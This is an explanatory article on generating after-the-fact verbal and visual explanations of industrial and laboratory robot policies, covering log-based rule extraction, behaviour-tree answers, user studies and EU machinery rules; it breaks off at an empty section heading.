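# Explaining What a Robot Did and Why: After-the-Fact Verbal and Visual Policy Explanations for Industrial and Laboratory Robots

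## What is a post-hoc explanation of a robot's policy, and who needs one?

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Engineers can write this rule by hand, or a learning algorithm can derive it from demonstrations or trial and error. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the policy, or of something the robot did while following it. People or software produce this account after the policy exists, without changing the policy. It may be a line of text on a screen, a spoken answer, a camera image with marked regions, or a replay of the motion. Explainable robotics, the field that develops such accounts, draws on research into explaining machine-learning models and on research into human-robot interaction.

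The need for explanations in factories has grown as robots have become more capable. A robot arm used to record a motion that a person had shown it and replay it with little or no change, as Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues recount in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023). A worker who had watched one cycle knew roughly what to expect from the rest. Engineers now expect a robot to apply what it learned to situations that nobody demonstrated, so what it has learned can differ from what the people around it think it has learned. This difference causes the most trouble with a cobot, a collaborative robot designed to work near people without a cage, because the person beside it has to plan around the arm's movements. Scientists who use laboratory robots to run experiments face a different problem, because they may not have been present when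 the robot produced the results they rely on.

### The missed part

Suppose a cobot stands beside a conveyor belt. A worker puts machined parts on the belt, a light barrier registers each one and sends a "part loaded" signal, and the cobot swings a camera over the part, photographs it and passes or rejects it. (The story is invented, though roboticists have used an inspection robot much like this one to demonstrate an algorithm that puts a policy into words.)

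The robot's state is the set of values that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment: whether the signal is on, whether the belt is running, where the arm is, and whether the camera is ready. Habibian and colleagues define a control policy as a mapping from states to actions. For this robot, part of the mapping could simply be that the robot inspects if the signal is on and the camera is ready, and waits if the signal is off.

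One afternoon a part travels the length of the belt and the arm stays still. The worker wants to know why.

Dust had settled on the light barrier, so its signal was off even though the part was on the belt. The robot's state registers the part only through that signal, so the policy selected "wait", as its designers intended for that state. The worker saw a failure even though the policy itself worked correctly. Much of the difficulty in explaining robots comes from this mismatch between what a bystander sees and the values the robot acts on.

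### Policy, decision, failure

A worker given an explanation of the whole policy would learn that the robot inspects whenever the loading signal is on and the camera is ready, and otherwise waits. This is useful to somebody on their first shift. It doesn't explain what happened this afternoon, although a worker who knows the rule can guess that the signal is worth checking.

An explanation of one decision gives the reason for what the robot did at a particular moment, such as waiting at 14:32 because the loading signal was off. People who ask for this usually have an alternative in mind. Here, the worker wants to know why the robot waited instead of inspecting, and a good answer identifies the value that determined which of the two it did. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues distinguish such contrastive explanations, which cover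 why a planner returned one trajectory instead of the one the user expected, from explanations of failure.

Explaining the failure itself requires looking beyond the policy to the sensors, motors and objects it depends on. In this case, the explanation would be that the light barrier did not register the part, probably because the barrier is dirty. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical aim of failure explanations as letting people diagnose and help with problems that might stop a robot from finishing its task. Naming the missing signal narrows the worker's search, but a robot with no sensor for dust can report only the signal, so a person still has to find the dust.

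All of these explanations are "post-hoc", but in two slightly different senses. A summary of the policy comes after the policy is built and may well come before the robot has inspected anything, while an account of the missed part comes after the robot has acted. In both cases, the explanation does not change the policy.

Two related practices have the same general purpose as post-hoc explanation. The first is announcing an intention, for example by lighting a lamp on the arm before it moves or showing on a screen which part the robot will pick next. The same sentence template can be used to announce an action or explain it afterwards. *When to Explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) gave a household robot a narrative message that could come before the task ("I will go to the kitchen to find the cup") or after it, in the past tense, with the added information that something had blocked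 the robot's path. Listeners can catch a mistake more easily in an announcement. If a robot says it will go to the kitchen and rolls into the bathroom, everyone notices within seconds. A worker who is told afterwards that the signal was off at 14:32 cannot look back at the state to check.

The other related approach is to make the policy readable from the start, for instance by writing it as a short list of rules or as a behaviour tree, a tree of conditions and actions that the robot checks repeatedly to decide what to do next. An explanation can then quote the rule the robot applied. A neural network contains no such readable rules, so software has to process the trained model to extract something a person can use. Habibian and colleagues describe a robot arm that learns to carry chair legs, where a program could extract the states that most affect success and highlight them on a display.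 A readable policy helps a great deal, but people still need explanations after the robot acts. A worker who knows the two-line conveyor policy by heart still cannot see whether the signal was on.

### True accounts and convincing ones

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it identifies what caused the robot's action, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Both are desirable, but an explanation can have one without the other.

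Suppose the screen beside the belt shows "Part skipped: out of reach". The worker remembers placing the part near the far edge and starts loading closer to the arm. The message is plausible but false. The dust is still there, the next part also goes by uninspected, and the worker now has a wrong theory of the robot that will take some effort to correct. If the screen had shown the name of an internal variable and a time stamp instead, the message would have been faithful, but it would not have convinced anyone without the manual.

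Learned policies can act for stranger reasons. Suppose a neural network decides from camera images when to inspect, and every tray in its training images was grey. A blue tray arrives and the arm stays still. "Waited because the tray is blue" could be true but sounds like a fault in the explanation software, while "waited because of poor lighting" sounds like a plausible technical reason. A worker asked to rate the two would quite likely prefer the second, even if the first were true. Ratings of how satisfying an explanation is therefore cannot replace a test of faithfulness, which requires an intervention, such as swapping in a grey tray and watching whether the arm moves.

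Designers can make the same error as users. Booth, a researcher quoted in Robotics 24/7's *MIT, Harvard Researchers Examine Cognitive Theories to Clarify Robot Explanations*, says confirmation bias is a big problem when researchers design an explanation method: "it looks good to us, and we ship it." X-HRI's *3rd Workshop on Explainability in Human-Robot Collaboration* warns that explanation methods carried over into physical robots often create an "illusion of explainability". Language models add to this concern because they write fluently regardless of what information they have. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model without access to the robot's logs may make up the answer.

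### Four people, four questions

People need different things from an explanation depending on what they have to do next. The reasoning below is based on the conveyor example, not on experimental findings.

The operator has perhaps ten seconds to act while the belt runs. They need to know whether the part went uninspected, whether it is safe to reach in, and whether to put the part back, wipe the sensor, or call someone. An explanation of why the policy has its particular form is of little use to them at that moment.

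A maintenance engineer later asks whether the problem will happen again. Forty missed signals in a week, all after the afternoon cleaning shift, point to a cause that a single incident would not reveal. To find such patterns, the engineer needs the sensor values and the policy branch the robot took over many cycles, and can understand variable names that the operator would not.

Missing measurements can bias a scientist's data, depending on why they are missing. If a laboratory robot that photographs vials skips one because of a loose cable, the experiment has lost a measurement. If the robot skips vials whose contents are too dark for its camera to detect, the missing measurements all come from one kind of sample, and the remaining data are biased. The scientist has to know which occurred, and the explanation has to be kept with the data set for as long as anyone uses it.

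An accident investigator needs faithfulness most. If a robot arm moved when it should have waited and struck someone's hand, the investigator wants the state the robot recorded at the time, the software version, and a way to compare the recorded state with what was physically there. A fluent summary written afterwards is closer to a witness statement, which the investigator has to check against the record before relying on it. A convincing summary may do harm if it leads the investigator to stop searching too early.

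### When people want an explanation

*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing its design before they collected data, and showed 186 participants 16 videos of robots. According to the file list in their repository, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, four videos showed successes, and two each showed errors, inabilities, suboptimal behaviour, uncertainty, unforeseen circumstances and violations of a social norm. After each video, participants indicated whether and how the robot should communicate, with options that included explaining why, apologising and asking for help.

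A why-explanation was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot was acting normally and successfully. The other responses suited a much narrower range of situations. In *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a notice from the doctoral training centre STAI CDT, Wachowiak names norm violations and uncertainty about how to fulfil a request as events that call for explanation. The researchers found no significant correlation between people's preferences and personal factors such as their general attitude to robots, so designers can begin with the situation and consider the user's personality later.

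*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of kitchen-cleaning scenarios, also found that people wanted explanations more when the robot's actions surprised them. They preferred a concise statement of the intention behind the confusing action and the relevant circumstances. Papagni's dissertation *Explainable artificial agents* (2022) identifies unexpected events and the beginning of an interaction as the moments most likely to require explanation. The beginning of an interaction fits the link with surprise, since a newcomer has few expectations that the robot could meet.

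An experiment at the University of Massachusetts Lowell comes closest to the case of the missed part. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 online participants watched a Baxter robot, a two-armed research and factory model, fail to hand over a cup that lay slightly out of reach. The researchers varied how the robot carried out the attempt and whether it shook its head, which gave six conditions that differed in how much causal information the motion conveyed. In every condition, participants said the robot should explain, though the researchers had evidently expected a more informative motion to reduce the need for words. Participants asked about the robot's intention when the arm kept moving, but about its previous behaviour when it did nothing. The worker at the belt is in the second situation, because an idle arm gives an observer nothing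 to interpret.

The 2025 study of user questions seems to contradict all this. Wachowiak and colleagues collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask a household robot, and had the participants rate how important each one was. Why-questions ranked second from the bottom. The highest-rated questions were about how the robot would deal with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that its actions are correct. Yet *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of the field, calls why-questions probably the most difficult and most important type.

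The studies probably conflict mostly because their participants saw different things. The 2025 participants read short scenarios and watched demonstration videos in which robots folded laundry or fried shrimp, largely without mishap. The 2024 participants did not much want a why-explanation when the robot succeeded either, but they did in every other situation. People ask why after watching a robot fail, whereas after a success they worry about future failures. The 2025 study also found that novices asked more about plain facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. This loosely supports giving operators and engineers different explanations, although only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot.

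All of these participants judged robots on a screen or page, mostly in home or service settings, and none had a production target. There is less evidence from people working beside a cobot. Verena Szojak observed people doing a bicycle assembly task with a six-axis cobot, asked them to think aloud as they worked, and interviewed them. According to Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026), a report from the Austrian research centre behind the study, they needed continuous feedback on the cobot's current state, guidance fitted to the situation rather than complex or generic explanations of the system, and simple formats such as short text cues and light signals.

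An earlier report from the centre, *Adaptive Explainability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), describes a cobot set up to go wrong occasionally, with delays, wrong parts and ambiguous movements, while researchers measured participants' pupil size and heart rate. Its findings are nearly identical to the later report's, and the two may well describe a single study, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Neither gives the number of participants. Even so, the result is a useful corrective to the video studies. People with their hands full of bicycle parts asked mainly for status and guidance that they could take in at a glance. A steady display of "no part loaded" would have let the conveyor worker spot the problem before the part had gone by, so no explanation would have been needed afterwards.

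People's stated preferences for explanations also change. Love and colleagues had eight older adults (mean age 82) ask a robot in their own homes to fetch objects, and made it fail in some trials. The participants generally wanted short messages, but after a failure they wanted more detail about the cause so that they could do something about it. In focus groups afterwards, one group had come to like longer explanations because they provided company, while the other would have preferred none, even after failures. Companionship is unlikely to matter much on a factory floor, but preferences probably change there too, so a factory that asks its staff only on the day the cobot arrives may get answers that no longer hold a month later.

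### What European law requires

The main EU law for factory robots is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Two of the mandatory health and safety requirements in its Annex III are relevant to explanation. In outline, one requires machinery with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate to operators, where relevant, what it is going to do and why. The other requires software that performs safety functions to allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions.

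The first of these duties is to announce planned actions. The second produces a record that an investigator can use, but the worker at the belt needs someone to interpret it. Neither is a general duty to explain to a co-worker, after the fact, why the robot let a part go by. The regulation also requires third-party assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*.

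The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now applies to machinery mostly indirectly. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the act's direct regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which have to apply from 2 August 2028, as SRD Rechtsanwälte explain in *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until the Commission has drafted them, nobody can know how much explanation they will require. The act's other date, 2 December 2027, applies to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, education and employment, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes.

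The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exception can cover a purpose-built robot that runs one series of experiments, but a standard cobot that a laboratory keeps on the bench for years would be hard to fit into it.

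## How can a robot put its whole policy into words?

A worker on a first shift beside the conveyor needs to know the rule the cobot follows. A card written by an engineer would go out of date when somebody changed the controller, and nobody can write one for a neural network by reading its weights. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, proposed that the robot compose the description itself from a record of its own behaviour. They argue that even co-workers who can read the control code may learn little from it about what the robot will do. Several later methods extend their procedure or use it as a baseline.

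### From a log to a sentence

The programmer first annotates the control code, marking which functions count as actions and which variables matter. While the robot works, each call to a marked function adds the action and the current values of those variables to a log. The rest of the procedure uses only this log, so it works the same way whether the controller is a set of if-then statements or a neural network.

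Software then turns the log into a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R, which scores the outcomes. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The simplest way to estimate T is to count transitions in the log. If the robot took action a in state s 20 times and ended up in s′ 15 times, T(s, a, s′) is about 0.75. Counting also recovers the policy, by showing how often the robot chose each action when it was in a given state.

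Under the Markov assumption, whoever marks the variables has to include every one that the robot's choice of action depends on. Suppose the conveyor robot inspects only every tenth part and keeps the count in an unmarked variable. In the log, the robot seems to inspect at random about a tenth of the time, and no description built from the log can recover the rule.

When a worker asks a question, the software matches it to one of a few fixed templates. "When do you inspect the part?" fits the template "When do you {action}?", so the software gathers every logged state in which the robot inspected. These states are lists of joint angles and sensor readings, which would mean nothing to the worker. The programmer therefore must supply communicable predicates, which are true-or-false tests on a state, each paired with a phrase the worker understands. One test might check whether the conveyor motor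 draws more than a certain current, and its phrase would be "the feed is on". Applying every predicate to a state turns it into a row of ones and zeros, and thousands of numerically different states produce the same row.

The software now needs a short logical expression that is true of the gathered rows and false of the others. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) describe this in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* as a set cover problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest combination of predicates that covers all the target states. Hayes and Shah solve it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a 1950s method for simplifying Boolean functions. A sentence template then joins the phrases with "and" and "or" to give a sentence like "I inspect the part when the feed is on and the part is reachable."

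### Working the minimisation by hand

The following calculation uses invented data and does not come from Hayes and Shah's paper. The conveyor robot has three predicates: F (the feed is on), D (the robot has detected a part) and R (the part is reachable). Each can be true or false, so the truth table has eight rows.

| F | D | R | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | robot inspects |
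| 1 | 1 | 0 | robot does not inspect |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | robot does not inspect |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | robot does not inspect |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | robot does not inspect |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | robot does not inspect |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | never occurs |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never occurs |

The last two rows never occur because the robot needs a detected part's position to work out whether it can reach the part.

Read straight from the table, the rule is "F and D and R". The algorithm tries to shorten it. An expression can be true or false of 101 and 001 without contradicting anything in the log, so the algorithm is free to treat these rows either way. It takes them together with 111, the one row that the expression has to cover, and looks for pairs that differ in a single position. Rows 111 and 101 differ only in D, so they merge into 1–1, where the dash means that D does not matter. Rows 101 and 001 differ only in F and merge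 into –01. The two results cannot merge any further, and only 1–1 covers 111. In symbols:

(F ∧ D ∧ R) ∨ (F ∧ ¬D ∧ R) = F ∧ R

The resulting rule, "F and R", is false in every row where the robot did not inspect, since four of those rows have R = 0 and the fifth, 011, has F = 0. No single predicate would work, because F is also true at 100, and D and R are both true at 011. "F and R" is therefore the shortest rule, and it does not need D.

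The description that Hayes and Shah generated for their own inspection robot omits detection in the same way. The omission is harmless as long as every reachable part is also detected. But if a software fault leaves the previous part's position in memory, R remains 1 when D falls to 0, and row 101 occurs for the first time. A controller that checks all three conditions will wait, but anyone relying on the short sentence will expect an inspection. Because nobody had observed the robot in this state, the algorithm filled it in with whichever value made the sentence shorter. Faults are especially likely to produce such unobserved states, and people are most likely to consult an explanation after a fault.

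### Three kinds of question

Asking the robot "When do you...?" about each action gives a description of its whole policy. Hayes and Shah also provide templates for two other questions.

The question "What will you do when...?" starts from a condition. If the worker asks what the robot will do when the feed is on, the software finds the logged states where F is true, looks up the actions the robot took in them, and describes the states in which it took each action. Using the table above, the software would answer that the robot inspects if the part is reachable and otherwise waits.

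To answer "Why didn't you...?", the robot compares its state at the time with the states in which it does take that action, and names the predicates that differ. In state 011, where a part is reachable and the feed is off, the robot would answer that it did not inspect because the feed was off.

Using the shortest rule also affects these answers. On the afternoon when dust covered the light barrier, a part went by uninspected. The feed was on, but the robot had detected no part and so had no reachable part, which is row 100. If the software compares this row with "F and R", the only difference is R, and the robot answers, "I did not inspect because the part was not reachable." The answer matches the robot's state, but the worker who hears it will probably start loading parts closer to the arm, the same mistake that an invented "out of reach" message would cause. A comparison with the longer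 rule would also have mentioned detection and given the worker a reason to check the sensor. A rule short enough for a newcomer to remember can therefore be too short for diagnosing a fault, so a factory might want to store both versions.

### The three demonstrations

Hayes and Shah tried their method on three types of controller. The first handled a delivery task on a grid, with nine predicates and a log of 250 observed actions. The second, with ten predicates, handled pole balancing, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The third, with six predicates, ran an inspection robot and was the closest to factory work. They planted a fault in this robot, and its answer correctly diagnosed the problem.

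In the pole-balancing case, the generated description differs from an expert's. The learned controller may balance the pole in a way the expert did not expect, which would make the generated description more accurate. Or the ten predicates may not be able to express what the controller does. Running the controller in states where the two descriptions predict different actions could show which is right, but comparing the texts alone would not.

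The size of the delivery log also matters. Nine predicates can form 2⁹ = 512 rows, and 250 actions can visit fewer than half of them. Many of the remaining rows are presumably impossible, since a robot cannot be in two places at once. But the log does not show which unseen rows are impossible and which have just not come up yet, so an algorithm that treats unseen rows as free will treat both kinds that way.

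Hayes and Shah report no study with human participants, so their claim that the method helps non-experts diagnose faults rests on these demonstrations. The closest evidence from people comes from *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), which explains the same type of policy in a different way. Chen, Boggess and Feng generated explanations of why a robot's plan contains one action instead of another and tested them with 100 online participants. The participants' understanding and trust rose, and their mental effort fell. This is encouraging for explanations drawn from Markov decision processes in general, but the participants were not working beside a robot.

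### Words that the controller may not contain

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on summarising learned policies, points out that an earlier method for describing robot behaviour in natural language takes its vocabulary from variables and functions chosen by an operator.

 

The other approaches reviewed in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* avoid this dependence, but some work only if the robot learns a small, readable policy from the start, and others need a complete model of the environment.

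A description can mention only things that someone has written a predicate for. If a neural network has learned to ignore blue trays and no predicate refers to colour, the software has to describe the robot's behaviour using whatever else it can test, such as the position of the part or the state of the feed. The resulting sentence may still fit the log quite well if, for example, the blue trays all arrived on one afternoon when the belt was running slowly.

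The controller may not use these predicates. In hand-written code for the conveyor robot, F, D and R could be variables that the program checks. If the controller is instead a network that maps camera pixels to motor commands, only the explanation software tests whether a part is "reachable", and the network may compute nothing equivalent. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that post-hoc explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to a decision. For a learned controller, the generated rule is a surrogate model, a simpler model that fits the observed behaviour. Showing that the rule also reflects what caused the behaviour takes separate tests.

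The cut-off points inside the predicates also affect how well the rules match the policy. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used several test cases, including a simulated mobile network in which a learned controller tilts the antennas. In their example, an expert defines "high" signal quality as anything above 13 decibels, but the controller's choices separate more cleanly at 10. They set such thresholds automatically by training a small decision tree on each measurement to find the values that best separate one action from another. With their own summarising method, rules using these thresholds matched 78.2% of the antenna controller's actions, compared with 67.1% when they split each measurement at its median. On a simulated lunar lander, the match rose from 33.8% to 49.0%.

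When software moves a threshold to fit the data, the explanation describes the robot more accurately but may mislead the listener. A cobot operator who hears "I stop when the force is high" has some idea of what a high force feels like, and the new threshold may not match it. Including the number in the sentence would fix this for an engineer, and perhaps for an experienced operator.

### Too few predicates, or too many

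Terra and colleagues also tested Hayes and Shah's method itself. They ran trained controllers for about 10,000 steps, generated descriptions from the logs, and turned the descriptions back into rules to see how often the rules would choose the same action as the controllers. Besides the antenna network and the lunar lander, they used pole balancing and a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. None of these four simulations involved a factory robot, but pole balancing is the type of problem Hayes and Shah had used.

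For pole balancing and the car, the method produced no explanation. Each predicate split one measurement into low and high, and the controllers' logs contained every possible combination. An expression that has to cover every combination simplifies to "always", which gives the listener no information. These problems also had the fewest measurements. Pole balancing has four, which makes 16 combinations, and the car has two, which makes four, so 10,000 steps easily cover them all. Hayes and Shah's ten predicates for pole balancing allowed 1,024 combinations and therefore much finer distinctions.

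The lunar lander has eight measurements and four possible actions. The method's rules for it matched only 42.8% of the controller's actions and contained about 57 conditions on average. The antenna rules matched 72.0% and contained about 17 conditions, which is still far more than an operator could take in during a ten-second stoppage.

Adding predicates makes the descriptions more precise, but the computation grows exponentially. Terra and colleagues give the complexity of the Quine-McCluskey algorithm as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates. This comes to about 120 for the six predicates of the inspection robot, 5,900 for ten, and 174 million for twenty. A cobot cell could easily need twenty to cover the guard door, the gripper, the light barriers and each fixture. Tabrez and colleagues put the running time at 60 to 120 seconds with only ten predicates. A factory could compute the answers to "When do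 you...?" overnight, since they do not depend on the robot's current situation, but it could not prepare for every condition that somebody might put into "What will you do when...?"

### Faster ways to find a description

Researchers began looking for better descriptions soon after the original paper. In *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies*, Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki (2019) aimed to make explanations robust and focused. Two more recent methods replace the Boolean minimisation.

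Tabrez and colleagues, whose team includes Hayes, use an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the unknowns can take only whole-number values. Their system, SPEAR, advises people whose behaviour it judges to be suboptimal, for instance by telling somebody in a burning building which areas to avoid. It does not describe the robot's own policy, but it has to solve the same problem of putting a set of states into words:

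minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every target state i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the description uses predicate j and 0 if it does not, and cⱼ is the penalty for using it, such as the length of its phrase. The value uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of target state i, so the constraint makes the description cover every target state. The value vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of state k, which the description should exclude. L is a large penalty for each such overlap. When no exact description exists, the software can therefore return one that covers slightly too much, whereas the exact method would fail.

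Tabrez and colleagues report that, in the simpler of their simulated evacuation cases, SPEAR found solutions within 50 seconds for nearly 10,000 predicates, and its running time grew linearly with the number of predicates. Comparing this with the older method's ten predicates may exaggerate the improvement, because SPEAR's predicates can include ready-made combinations such as "in the central hallway and carrying a fire extinguisher", and fourteen basic tests yield more than 16,000 combinations. Linear growth is still an advantage if a programmer can choose a few hundred useful predicates in advance.

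Terra and colleagues instead group similar logged states for an action into clusters, keep the most frequent states in each cluster, and report the predicate values that all of these states share. The method always produces a description, and its computation grows linearly with the number of predicates. With simple low-high predicates, it was no more accurate than Hayes and Shah's method on the lunar lander (41.4% against 42.8%). A finer vocabulary helped more, as going from two levels per measurement to five (from "very low" to "very high") raised the average match across the four problems from 74.7% to 80.2%.

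The descriptions also grew longer, from about 15 conditions to 20. The system's answer about when it would tilt an antenna upwards began with two alternatives of five conditions each and continued with more. The system uses a language model only to translate the question into a database query, because the models the researchers tried for writing the answer left out some of the information.

### Rare states

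Every method that starts from a log depends on what happened during recording. If a jam occurs once in 2,000 actions, a log of 250 actions has about an 88% chance of containing no jam. On a production line, where nearly every cycle is the same, recording for longer mostly adds copies of the same few rows.

Summaries built by clustering can leave out rare states by design. Terra and colleagues got the best match by keeping only the most frequent 70% of the states in each cluster. When they kept all the states, average accuracy fell from 67.4% to 63.1%, and they conclude that the infrequent states are most likely outliers. Treating them as outliers is sensible in a summary of normal operation, but a cobot's infrequent states include the jam, the open guard door and the hand on the belt, when a co-worker most needs to know what the robot will do.

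An average match rate can hide such gaps. Terra and colleagues let the extracted rules control the simulations in place of the original controller. In pole balancing, rules that chose the right action 73% of the time earned only about 17% of the highest recorded score, because a few wrong actions at critical moments were enough to let the pole fall. Errors mattered less in the car simulation, where rules with a match rate of up to 94% could complete the task. A factory would do better to check a description separately for each safety-relevant state than to rely on one overall percentage.

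Another option is to select states by how much depends on them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes summaries that use Q-values, a learned controller's own estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. A common measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

I(s) is small when every action leads to much the same result, so the summary can skip the state. If one action passes the part and another crushes it, I(s) is large, and the summary should include the state even if the robot encountered it only once. The method can't pick out states the robot never encountered, and a hand-written controller has no Q-values from which to calculate I(s).

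The same survey covers summaries that list landmarks, which are milestones the controller tries to reach, and any fixed order among them. This form would suit many laboratory procedures. A chemist may care less about the exact conditions for each arm movement than about whether the robot always weighs the sample before adding the solvent.

### Descriptions that cover too much

A description of when a robot takes an action is too broad if it covers states in which the robot doesn't take that action, and too narrow if it misses states in which the robot does. For example, "F and R" is too broad for a controller that also checks detection, because it covers state 101. A description that leaves out infrequent states in which the robot takes the action is too narrow.

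People seem to like broad descriptions. Tabrez and colleagues showed 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics three versions of the advice for each of five tasks. For a task in which a robot cleared a table, the first version gave object numbers and coordinates, the second specified the red cereal and the purple cereal, and the third just mentioned cereals. Nine of the 12 said they would choose the broad version for further tasks because it was shorter and took less mental effort. In the two simple navigation tasks, participants on average preferred the raw numbers to the exact wording, which suggests that precise sentences can be harder to use than the figures they replace.

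The study was small, and the participants were experts who had seen the best behaviour before they ranked the versions. Their rankings show which versions they found easy to read, but not whether somebody acting on a loose description would make mistakes.

How much harm an overly broad description does depends on the action it describes. If people are told that the whole central hallway is on fire when only parts of it are, they take an unnecessary detour. Similarly, a cobot that announces "I may move whenever the feed is on" will make people wait more often than necessary. But if a cobot announces "I stop when somebody is near me" and its scanner covers only the front, someone approaching from behind could rely on a safeguard that isn't there. Descriptions of when a robot moves can therefore safely err on the broad side, but descriptions of when it stops should err on the narrow side. SPEAR's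 formula can err only on the broad side because its constraint makes the description cover every target state, so designers would have to change it before using it to describe when a robot stops.

### Rules that apply to any part

The predicates so far refer to fixed things, such as the feed or the part. A robot that handles forty trays would need forty versions of each predicate. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that finds logical rules from examples, can avoid this by putting variables in the rules. From examples of when the robot did and did not act, the method might learn "inspect X if the feed is on and X is reachable", which holds for any part X.

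*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this technique to learn separate rules for each action from a trained controller's behaviour. A person still has to define the predicates. The simulated test problems include a road intersection and a warehouse in which several robots cooperate. The paper's main addition is a set of measurements that do not depend on asking users. The activation rate measures how well the rules for an action agree with what the controller does. It is calculated separately for each action, so it can reveal poor rules for "stop" even when the rules for "continue" are good. Feature coverage measures how much each predicate contributes to the controller's decisions.

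They also measure the distance between two sets of rules, both in how they are written and in what they mean. They use this distance to track how a controller changes during training and whether several controllers come to behave alike. A factory could use the same comparison after a software update. If the new controller passes and rejects the same parts but approaches the belt under different conditions, the people working beside it need to know before the next shift, and a list of changed rules is quicker to read than a complete new description. But like the rules themselves, the comparison can miss behaviour that the predicates don't describe. If the update makes the robot ignore blue trays and no predicate refers to colour, the two sets of rules may be identical.

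## How can a robot explain one action it took or failed to take?

A rule extracted from a log describes what a robot usually does, but a worker who saw a part go by at 14:32 is asking about that moment. A predicate-based answer to "Why didn't you...?" can only compare the moment with a summary of the robot's usual behavior, which may omit the condition that mattered. If the robot runs a program with a readable structure, software can look up which conditions the robot checked at 14:32 and what each check returned.

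### Reading the answer off a behaviour tree

Suppose the conveyor robot now has a gripper and a longer job. It picks each part off the belt, photographs it and places it in a tray. A programmer has written the job as this behaviour tree:

- handle part (fallback)
  - process part (sequence)
    - part loaded? (condition)
    - pick part (action)
    - camera ready? (condition)
    - photograph part (action)
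    - place part (action)
  - wait (action)

The controller regularly sends a signal, called a tick, to the top of the tree. The tick passes down through the branches in the order listed, and every node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A fallback node also runs its children in order, but tries the next one only if the previous one failed.

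At 14:32, the signal from the dusty light barrier is off, so "part loaded?" returns "failure". "Process part" therefore fails without running its other children, and "handle part" moves on to "wait".

Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, wrote algorithms that answer questions by walking through a behavior tree. Their robot, a one-armed mobile Fetch, collects screws, gears and housing parts in a caddy so that workers can assemble a gearbox. To answer "Why are you doing this?", the software starts at the running node and climbs until it finds an ancestor with a different name, skipping nodes that only manage retries. If a worker asks while the conveyor robot is closing its gripper, the answer is "I pick part in order to process part." The grammar is rough because the software joins the nodes' names.

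To explain a failure, the software looks for a fallback node that succeeded only after one of its earlier children failed, then finds the failed check underneath. For the missed part, this gives "I could not process part because part loaded? failed." If the robot is retrying a step, the answer also includes the attempt number.

Behavior trees for real tasks can be many levels deep, so Han and colleagues sort the nodes into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. A worker can ask for the goal first and then for the steps that lead to it. The wording of the answers still depends on whoever named the nodes, and a name like "chk_3" would be useless as an answer. Many trees are hand-crafted, including the one LeMasurier et al. built for their explanation system.

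The circumstances behind a robot's action are probably more useful to a surprised worker than the robot's goal. In the kitchen survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, 33 people rated possible explanations of unexpected robot actions from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave only the robot's overall goal averaged 1.59, while those that named the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. The participants read about a household robot, but the finding probably applies to industrial robots too, since a worker who has just watched a part go by uninspected already knows what the robot is for.

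### Searching for a change that would have mattered

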